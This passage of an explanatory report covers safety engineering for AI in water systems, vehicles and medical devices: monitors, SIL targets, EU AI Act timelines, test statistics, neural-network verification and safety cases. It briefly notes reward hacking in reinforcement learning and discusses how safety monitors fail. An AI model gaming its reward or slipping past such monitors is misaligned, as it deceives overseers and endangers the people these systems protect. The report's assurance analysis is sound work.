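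If the safeguard uses the same sensor as the main system, one wrong reading can defeat both. MCAS acted on a single angle sensor, so a second computer reading that sensor would not have caught the error. In the waterworks, the slimed probe would also give a Simplex monitor a falsely low chlorine reading. The rover's neural network and monitor shared a laser scanner. Nesti and colleagues reasonably preferred it to a camera because it measures distance directly and its data need no learned component to process. But if the scanner missed a glass door, the network might steer towards it and the monitor would not intervene.

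Even a separate sensor has to work in the conditions it is meant to detect. The Therac-25 had chambers that measured the dose, but the concentrated beam overwhelmed them, so they showed a low dose when the patient was receiving a massive one. The operator in Tyler had no other measurement.

### The cost of needless interventions

On some days, operators at one clinic saw an average of 40 warnings from the Therac-25 about the dose rate. The machine usually let them continue by pressing a single key, and they learned to do so without investigating. Requiring a full restart every time would have made them take the warnings more seriously, but also needlessly delayed many patients' treatment.

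A monitor for unfamiliar inputs involves the same compromise. Even on familiar images, SafeML's 1% threshold would produce false alarms for 1% to 3% of signs, depending on how closely the three colours vary together. A vehicle that passes 200 signs a day would needlessly fall back to simpler control two to six times. That may be acceptable if the fallback only leaves a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, but not if it stops the vehicle on a motorway.

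Making a safeguard less sensitive reduces false alarms but also reduces protection. The rover's corridor was about two metres wide, so Nesti and colleagues kept the safety margins at its sides small to avoid frequent stops. They considered these margins sufficient because the network could not command a speed above 1 metre per second. The protection at the sides therefore depended partly on a limit within the component that the monitor was supposed to guard against.

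The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter aircraft and pulls it up before it hits the ground. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's priorities, in order, as doing no harm, not interfering with the pilot and preventing collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

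This order makes sense for fighter pilots, who often fly close to the ground or to each other on purpose. An unexpected climb could cause a collision with another aircraft in the formation. Pilots might also switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and then it could not save them.

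## Safety standards and laws for AI in infrastructure and medicine

A backup controller or automatic shut-off protects people only if it works when needed, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be and check that it is. Engineers use standards for this, which are technical documents that expert committees agree on. Laws determine which products need checking and by whom. Most of the main safety standards predate the wide use of machine learning, and the EU's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply until December 2027 for infrastructure and August 2028 for medicine.

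### What certification involves

Certification is a formal confirmation that a product, or a company's way of developing it, meets stated requirements. For many products, the manufacturer does its own assessment and signs a declaration. For riskier ones, it may hire a certification company, or the law may require a notified body, an organisation that an EU government has designated for the task. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, another person in the same company can assess the least critical functions, but a separate organisation must assess the most critical ones.

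Assessors mostly examine documents. They compare the hazard analysis, design, failure calculations and test records with the clauses of the standard. They may also watch some tests or visit the factory.

A certificate applies to one version of a product, for a stated use and under stated conditions. The standards accept a low rate of failure, so a certified product can still fail. The certificate also doesn't cover the system around the product, so a certified chlorine monitor gives little protection if the utility connects it to a valve that sticks. An assessment can also rest on a wrong assumption, as when the FAA certified the 737 MAX with too low a hazard grade for MCAS. To clear most AI devices, the FDA instead judges whether the device is equivalent to one already on sale.

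Most standards are voluntary, but laws can give companies a strong reason to follow them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that an AI system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one requested by the European Commission and listed in the EU's official journal. A company that uses another method must itself show that the method is good enough.

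### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Under IEC 61508, engineers first identify situations that could injure people and assess how dangerous each one is. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), they then set a maximum probability of failure to address random faults and follow prescribed development methods to address design errors.

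ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) gives an order of priority for reducing risk. Engineers should first design out the hazard if they can, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. In the waterworks, using a pump too small to cause an overdose is an example of the first step, and adding a separate monitor that closes the chlorine line is an example of the second.

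The safety integrity level (SIL) of a protective function depends on how much the function has to reduce risk. IEC 61508 uses one scale for functions that have to act at most once a year and another for those that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Acts at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Acts more often: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
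| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the dosing controller would send dangerously over-chlorinated water into the mains once in ten years if nothing stopped it. The utility decides that it can tolerate this once in 2,000 years. The highest acceptable chance that the monitor fails when needed is the tolerable frequency divided by the frequency without protection:

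(1/2,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.005, or 1 in 200

This is within the range for SIL 2. The utility can't count on operators to notice overdoses, because their screen shows only the slimed probe's reading. If operators would notice nine in ten, the monitor could fail one time in 20 and SIL 1 would be enough.

Engineers then check whether the equipment meets the target. Suppose the monitor's probe, electronics and valve together develop a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years. The fault remains until the next test, on average half a test interval later. The chance that the monitor is out of order at any moment is therefore about *λT*/2, where *λ* is the number of hidden faults per year and *T* is the number of years between tests. With a yearly test, this is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, twice the limit. Testing every three months lowers it to 0.0025.

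This calculation covers only random hardware failures. For software, as in aviation, the level determines how strict the development methods must be. Calling a program "SIL 2" means that its developers used the methods required for that level, but its failure rate may never have been measured.

### Why learned components fit badly

The prescribed methods for software start from a specification, but developers of a learned component start from data. ISO/IEC point out that adding more data can make a model worse, because the model may fit common cases at the expense of rare but dangerous ones. A waterworks that added ten more years of ordinary readings to its training data could end up with a controller that handles floods worse. A model that keeps learning in service also moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

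The formula for hidden faults doesn't help either, because a trained network has no parts that wear out and so no value of *λ*.

According to ISO/IEC, some functional safety standards forbid AI. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) concludes that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the particular characteristics of machine learning. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) argues that tests are less informative for machine learning because it is non-deterministic. That reason is doubtful for a network that has stopped learning. The bigger problem is that a correct answer to one input is weak evidence that the network will answer a slightly different input correctly.

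### Sorting AI by its role and by how well engineers can analyse it

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report that describes methods without making any of them compulsory. It proposes sorting AI on two scales, one of which is the usage level, which depends on how closely the AI is involved in a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system and able to make its decisions automatically | A network that decides when to close the chlorine line |
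| A2 | Part of the safety system but unable to make its decisions | A network that checks the monitor's probe for slime |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the shut-off program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions possible | A tool that suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A learned dosing controller whose errors the monitor has to catch |
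| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model on a separate computer that forecasts chlorine purchases |

The other scale is the technology class, which depends on whether engineers have adequate methods for analysing the AI. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. A small model of a well-understood physical relationship, such as how chlorine decays with time and temperature, might qualify. Class II technology does not fully meet existing standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that would be enough to justify its use. Nobody yet knows of a sufficient set of methods for Class III. A large language model that decides when to close the chlorine line would probably combine Class III with usage level A1, the hardest combination to justify.

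Giving the AI a different role may therefore be easier than proving that it is safe. A neural network that doses the chlorine is at level C if a simple, separate monitor can overrule it, and most of the proof then concerns the monitor. The network's failure rate still affects how reliable the monitor must be. If the network caused an overdose once a year instead of once in ten years, the monitor's highest acceptable chance of failure would drop from 0.005 to 0.0005, and the function would need SIL 3.

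ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The German standards body DIN, on its project page *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as requirements to use alongside existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, an early version that can still change considerably, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The finished series will be a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is not yet settled enough for a full standard.

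### Four standards for road vehicles

Each of the main standards for automated cars answers a different question. The Cruise crash shows where each would apply.

| Standard | Question | Example from the Cruise crash |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Could a malfunction make the car dangerous? | A broken laser sensor, though investigators found no faulty hardware |
| ISO 21448 | Could the car be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned? | Losing track of a pedestrian after another car hit her |
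| ISO/PAS 8800 | Is the AI inside the car good enough for its safety task? | Whether the training data included people lying on the road |
| UL 4600 | Does the whole argument that the vehicle is safe hold up? | Whether Cruise could justify pulling over after hitting a possible person |

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars and grades hazards from A, the lowest, to D. The grade depends on how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. For a potentially fatal fault in an everyday driving situation, the grade is B if almost any driver could handle it and D if many could not. A robotaxi has no driver to keep control, so the same fault can rise from B to D.

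ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds to the older standards by covering matters such as training data and a model's performance limits, which ISO 26262 does not address in detail. ISO's draft also has a section on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its principal author. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. It also requires an independent assessment of that argument. But it sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could both satisfy it with very different targets, as long as each could defend its own.

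### Risk management and software in medical devices

Manufacturers use ISO 14971 to judge whether a medical device's risks are acceptable. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risks and weighs those that remain against the device's benefits. It must also keep collecting information after the device is sold. The standard doesn't define acceptable risk, so the manufacturer of an insulin pump, for example, has to set its own limits and justify them.

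A joint British and American guide, BS/AAMI 34971 (2023), applies this process to machine learning. It covers hazards such as unrepresentative training data and users who trust the output too much. The manufacturer of a sepsis alarm, for example, would have to consider how the alarm performs when the patient population changes and what happens if nurses take its silence as reassurance. The guide doesn't specify how many missed cases are acceptable.

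IEC 62304 covers only how carefully a company develops and maintains medical device software. It sorts software into three classes by the injury it could contribute to. Software is in Class A if it can't contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, in Class B if the possible injury is not serious, and in Class C if the injury could be serious or fatal. Class C requires the most detailed design and checking. An insulin-dosing algorithm would normally be in Class C, since too much insulin can kill.

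Like aviation's DO-178C, IEC 62304 covers software that engineers write from requirements, so a developer can follow it perfectly and still train a model on the wrong patients. ISO/IEC 5338 (2023), a general standard for AI life cycles, covers some of the missing steps, including data preparation and continued checks of a model in use. It is not specific to medicine, so manufacturers have to combine it with IEC 62304 themselves.

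### Which systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

Most medical AI falls under the *AI Act*'s rule for regulated products. An AI system is high-risk under this rule if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. EU law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alarm, an insulin-dosing algorithm or TruDi's labelling of arteries would probably be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. A general chatbot usually does not qualify, even if people use it as a medical device, because its maker does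 not present it as one.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses has an entry for infrastructure, which covers safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to *Recital 55*, these are included because a failure could endanger the life and health of large numbers of people. The road traffic part covers traffic management, such as traffic lights, and not cars. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, through which the Act's requirements are meant to apply to them later.

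*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the European Union's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception matters because the provider decides the intended purpose. Tandem's t:connect app, which was conventional software, looked like a convenience, but its crashes drained insulin pumps' batteries. An AI feature with the same effect should count as a safety component, even if its maker describes it as a convenience.

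The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page shows how hard the definition is to apply. Its high-risk examples include an AI pressure sensor in a water network, a system that adjusts traffic lights, and AI that detects anomalies in a power grid to support decisions about shutdowns. But it excludes AI that warns a grid control room of a coming outage, on the grounds that the warning is only one of several safeguards and a false warning would not cause an outage.

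That reasoning does not account for missed warnings. FirstEnergy's operators did nothing in 2003 partly because they took the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. The page also leaves out a system that forecasts grid imbalances, although it says that errors could affect the grid's stability. These examples come from draft guidance, so the Commission can still change them.

### What the Act requires, and from when

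Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training and test data, and keep technical documentation. The system must record events automatically, include instructions that state its limits, and be appropriately accurate and robust. People must be able to oversee it, which includes being aware of automation bias. Providers also need a quality management system and must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents.

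Unlike IEC 61508, the Act contains no table of maximum failure rates. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards.

For medical devices, the notified body that already assesses the device also assesses the AI requirements. The amendments let these bodies start this work under their existing status, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. For infrastructure, providers assess their own systems. Among the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. A company could therefore sell a machine-learning controller for a city's water supply after assessing it itself, while an insulin-dosing algorithm needs an independent assessment. This difference is hard to justify by the number of people at risk, although utilities may have other regulators.

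The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to infrastructure on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. They will now apply to infrastructure on 2 December 2027 and to medical devices and other regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Commission wanted the transition period to begin only after it confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension.

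If a company sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. This exemption spares companies from reassessing products with a long record of safe use, but it also gives them a reason to delay improvements. For example, a company might keep selling an ageing sepsis model because a better one would need a full assessment.

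### Machinery that keeps learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It covers equipment such as industrial robots, whose safety components can include a vision system that detects people. If a safety component has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, its manufacturer must have a notified body assess it instead of relying on self-assessment, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. The phrase clearly covers a component that keeps learning after sale. It less clearly covers one whose training has ended, although that component could also fail to detect a person.

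The regulation also bars self-evolving control systems from making a machine act outside its defined task and space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at any time. Data on safety-related decisions must be kept for a year, which would give investigators a record after an accident.

The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer should then need only one assessment for a machine and its AI. EUROGIP notes that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation will apply for more than 18 months without these requirements.

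### Late standards and premature rules

Standards lag behind deployment. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022. TR 5469 did not appear until January 2024, and its successor is unfinished. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards to support the AI Act. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of the field, lists at least six other international AI standards that were still under development.

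The amending regulation lists late standards as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules. Patients and the public will therefore wait longer for the Act's protection, though existing laws on medical devices and vehicles still give them some protection.

The opposite worry is that premature rules would lock in poor methods. Companies build tools and train staff around whatever a standard requires, and assessors may hesitate to accept anything else. If regulators had required neural networks to pass aviation's code-coverage tests, for example, developers would have produced long reports of almost no value. Requirements can also outlast their usefulness, as did Spain's fixed-proportion rule for reactive power, which kept wind and solar plants from helping to control voltage.

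This is a good argument against prescribing how to test a model while experts still disagree about the method. It is much weaker against duties that do not depend on the test method, such as keeping logs, reporting injuries and stating the conditions a system is suitable for. Lawmakers could have let those duties apply in 2026 and postponed only the ones that need detailed standards.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission must now request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that a manufacturer can follow one set. The Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, and the standards will have to specify what that means, so the people who write them will have a lot of influence. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for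 AI*, 2026).

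## Test evidence and safety cases

When a standard sets a limit of one dangerous failure per ten million hours, the manufacturer has to show that its product meets that limit. Engineers can use records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will stick. No such records exist for a newly trained neural network, so the most direct evidence comes from running the system and counting its failures. This takes too long when the limit is very low, so engineers have to combine test results with other evidence in a safety case.

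### How long a system must run without failing

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and a failure in one hour is no more or less likely because of what happened in another. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−*rT*). For a convincing test, a system with a failure rate of *r* or worse should have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−*rT*) to 0.05 gives *rT* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

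*T* ≈ 3/*r*

| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | About 3,400 years | About 3.4 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | About 340,000 years | About 340 years |

The middle row gives the limit at the second-highest safety integrity level for a function that operates continuously, and the last row gives aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

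The same rule works for separate trials. Tan notes that *n* trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. The 250 safe patients in Utah therefore could not rule out serious harm to about 1 in 80. Modest targets are practical to test under this rule. Pai allowed the sign detector for taxiing aircraft to miss one sign in 5,000, which would take 15,000 signs without a miss to demonstrate.

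The result, often called "95% confidence", means that a system whose dangerous-failure rate is at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. A system ten times better than the limit still has a 26% chance of at least one dangerous failure during the test, and so of failing. After a single failure, the required time rises to about 4.7/*r*, and only if the engineers leave the system unchanged.

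### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

That would show only that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of events. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million injury-free miles would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

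Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, so the distance is now feasible. But Waymo needed a large fleet on public roads to drive that far, and Kalra and Paddock's conclusion was that test driving alone could not show the cars were safe before the public used them.

### When past operation stops counting

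The 3/*r* rule also assumes that test conditions match those in use. A thousand units can accumulate 30,000 test hours in 30 hours, but those hours cover little more than one day's weather.

Failures may not be independent. If one flood can disable every pump in a region, a dry year without failures across a thousand pumps provides much less evidence of reliability than a thousand independent trials would. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can matter a lot. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case in which further successes eventually reduce the confidence that a cautious assessor can justify. A long run of successes could come from a very reliable system or from a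 mediocre one whose successes and failures come in long streaks. Without other evidence, the assessor can't rule out the second explanation.

Somebody also has to notice and classify every failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In their hypothetical example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures but not their type, so all four could have been missed dangers. They found that reliability claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. Some failures are hard to classify even with a detailed log. If the monitor makes the car brake and there is no crash,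 analysts need a simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed without the intervention.

Software updates cause the most trouble for test evidence because failure-free hours with an old version of a network may not apply to a retrained one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test evidence must come from the same version of the software, and that data from earlier versions is probably unusable for learned components because nobody can explain what has changed inside them. If a fleet of 3,000 cars drives 300 miles per car each day and receives new software every month, each version covers about 27 million miles, a tenth of the distance needed to assess the rate of road deaths. A developer that fixes faults quickly may therefore have less evidence that its car is safe, even if the fixes make the car safer.

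*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that owners who rely on another company's language model may not control its updates.

### What prior evidence can add

Starting again from zero after every change is too strict if engineers have good reasons to expect the system to be safe. Assessors can use Bayesian inference to take those reasons into account. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But if the test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

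Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this method to road deaths. Their assessor has a confidence *θ* that a car already meets its design target, a death rate *ε* that is 100 times lower than the human rate *p*. The least favourable prior puts the rest of the probability just above *p*, where a car that is too dangerous is hardest to detect. Without any deaths, the distance needed to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then about:

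*n* ≈ ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

| Confidence in the target before driving | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the same formula. The last row shows the method's main weakness. An assessor who is 95% confident at the start doesn't need any road evidence, so the result depends mostly on where that confidence came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is a much better basis than the manufacturer's unexplained figure of 1 in 100 billion for the Therac-25. Under this method, no amount of driving can support a claim that the death rate is below the target *ε*, because the assessor started with no evidence for a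 lower rate.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extended this approach to a new operating domain. In its example, a car that has driven safely in a city in winter will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult conditions are less common. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 90%.

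Those 1,000 winter scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less. This discount seems a reasonable compromise between ignoring the old evidence and counting it in full. But the calculation assumes that the car stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### What formal verification can prove

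Formal verification can provide some of the evidence that doesn't come from operation. It uses mathematical proof, which can cover every input within a range, whereas a test checks one input at a time. For the waterworks, engineers might want to prove that the neural network never raises the dose when the chlorine reading is between 3.5 and 4.0 mg per litre.

Many verification programs pass ranges of values through the network. Suppose one unit doubles the chlorine reading and subtracts the water flow, which is between 1 and 2. Its output must then be between 5 and 7. The program calculates such a range for every unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the final output. If that range contains no dose increase, the proof is complete.

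The ranges are often too wide because the simplest calculation treats related values as if they varied independently. The program can then split the inputs into smaller ranges and repeat the calculation. The number of smaller input ranges can grow extremely quickly, which is one reason large networks are hard to verify.

Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven programs on 25 sets of problems. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 programs on 30 sets. The 2026 problems included:

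| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers based on transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes very slightly |
| Predictor of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction stays stable when up to 16 inputs change |
| Planner for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Power flows and voltages stay within or close to their limits |
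| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The label stays the same if pixels change slightly |
| General image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all of its pixels change |

These are the sizes of the networks that researchers tried to verify. A program scored nothing on a problem if it ran out of time. The network with 138 million parameters was in both competitions. Large language models have billions of parameters, so such proofs are more realistic for a small controller than for a medical chatbot.

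Even a correct proof may cover less than it seems to. The two transformer networks label only about 60% of images correctly, so a proof that a label stays the same can apply to a wrong label. More generally, Tan points out that a checker can correctly verify a formal specification that leaves out part of the real requirement. A proof that the waterworks' network never raises the dose at high readings would not prevent the overdose in the first section, because the slime-coated probe gave low readings.

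The verification program may also contain errors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, which discourages guessing. In 2026 the organisers also tightened their checks on counterexamples, inputs that supposedly violate a property. Under the old tolerance for rounding errors, they could accept both one program's proof of a property and another's counterexample to it.

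### A small safety case

Tests, proofs and failure calculations each cover part of a system, and a safety case sets out how they fit together. Lee and colleagues describe its three elements: claims, which are true-or-false statements; evidence, such as test results, which establishes facts; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

Take the waterworks' learned dosing controller and the monitor that can close the chlorine line, with the same targets as before and invented evidence. The main claim is that dangerously over-chlorinated water will enter the mains no more than once in 2,000 years. The argument is that this happens only if the controller orders an overdose and the monitor fails to stop it. It relies on three smaller claims:

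| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller orders a dangerous overdose at most once in ten years | Ten identical works used it for three years each without one |
| The monitor misses at most one overdose in 200 | It closed the line in all of 600 trials |
| Nothing causes both to fail together | Drawings show separate computers, probes and valves |

The 3/*r* rule gives the amounts of evidence for the first two claims. If all three claims are true, the yearly chance of an overdose reaching the mains is at most 1/10 × 1/200, or 1 in 2,000.

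A reviewer then finds in the maintenance records that one technician cleans both probes on the same visit. If the technician misses a visit, slime can make both probes read too low. The third claim can therefore no longer be relied on, and the multiplication is invalid without it. If slime on both probes causes one in ten of the controller's overdoses, the yearly chance becomes 1/10 × (1/10 + 9/10 × 1/200), or about 1 in 96.

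If the testers cleaned the probes beforehand, the 600 trials could not have revealed this problem, and more trials of the same kind would not help. The utility could give the monitor a sensor that slime doesn't affect and then revise the safety argument.

### From data to deployment with AMLAS

The first claim in this example treats the controller as a closed box. Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, guides developers in building the part of a safety case that deals with a learned component. Imrie and colleagues describe its six stages:

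1. **Scoping.** Developers describe the system and its surroundings and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into terms that engineers can build to, such as how many false alarms and missed objects are acceptable.
3. **Data.** They specify what makes the data relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For a skin-cancer classifier, for example, at least three experts might have to check each image.
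4. **Learning.** They train candidate models, record their design choices and select the best one from internal tests.
5. **Verification.** Testers check whether the selected model meets the safety requirements.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the model inside the whole system and log its errors.

Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. If the model fails a stage, the developers return to an earlier one.

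AMLAS was designed for models that learn from labelled examples. In 2025 Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, which usually takes place in a simulator. This kind of training has no fixed set of examples to inspect, so the third stage instead produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. The simulator has to reproduce the real world accurately and cover the conditions the system will meet. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. Developers also have to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through unintended behaviour.

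The method was demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its destination before running out of energy, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in unsafe zones.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Independent tests, random starts | Independent tests, starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
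| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements until the independent team started it close to the obstacle, when it failed two of them. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage.

The earlier passes were also weaker evidence than they look. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% is consistent with a true rate of about 57% to 63%. The original requirement was that the vehicle should spend no more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the tests measured the average number of steps there, and an average of 15.9 is compatible with many trips that exceeded 20.

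### Recording doubts in Assurance 2.0

A reviewer has to notice gaps like these, and Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes searching for them part of the safety case. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) that it adds "defeaters", recorded objections that developers must either answer or openly accept as remaining risks. The uncleaned probes would be a defeater in the waterworks case.

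Assurance 2.0 also adds side claims, which state what must be true for a step in the argument to be valid. For instance, multiplying 1/10 by 1/200 requires a side claim that the two failures are independent. Assurance 2.0 also restricts arguments to five types of step. Developers can make an abstract claim more specific, replace a claim with an equivalent one, divide it into smaller claims, support it by calculation or connect it to evidence. In the delivery vehicle example, the developers replaced a limit on each trip with a limit on the average. The two limits are not equivalent, so the developers could not have shown the equivalence that Assurance 2.0 requires.

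Assurance 2.0 aims for a conclusion that no credible new information would overturn. This is hard to achieve for a learned component because nobody can list all the inputs it might get wrong. Chen and colleagues also find that Assurance 2.0 lacks a standard way to check that a safety case is complete. They propose examining each phase of development under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. At the waterworks, a review of measurement might have led someone to check who was responsible for cleaning the probes.

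### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, criticised safety cases in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Her main concern was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. She thinks they should instead try to show that it is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does. Chen and colleagues give this concern some support, observing that developers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made.

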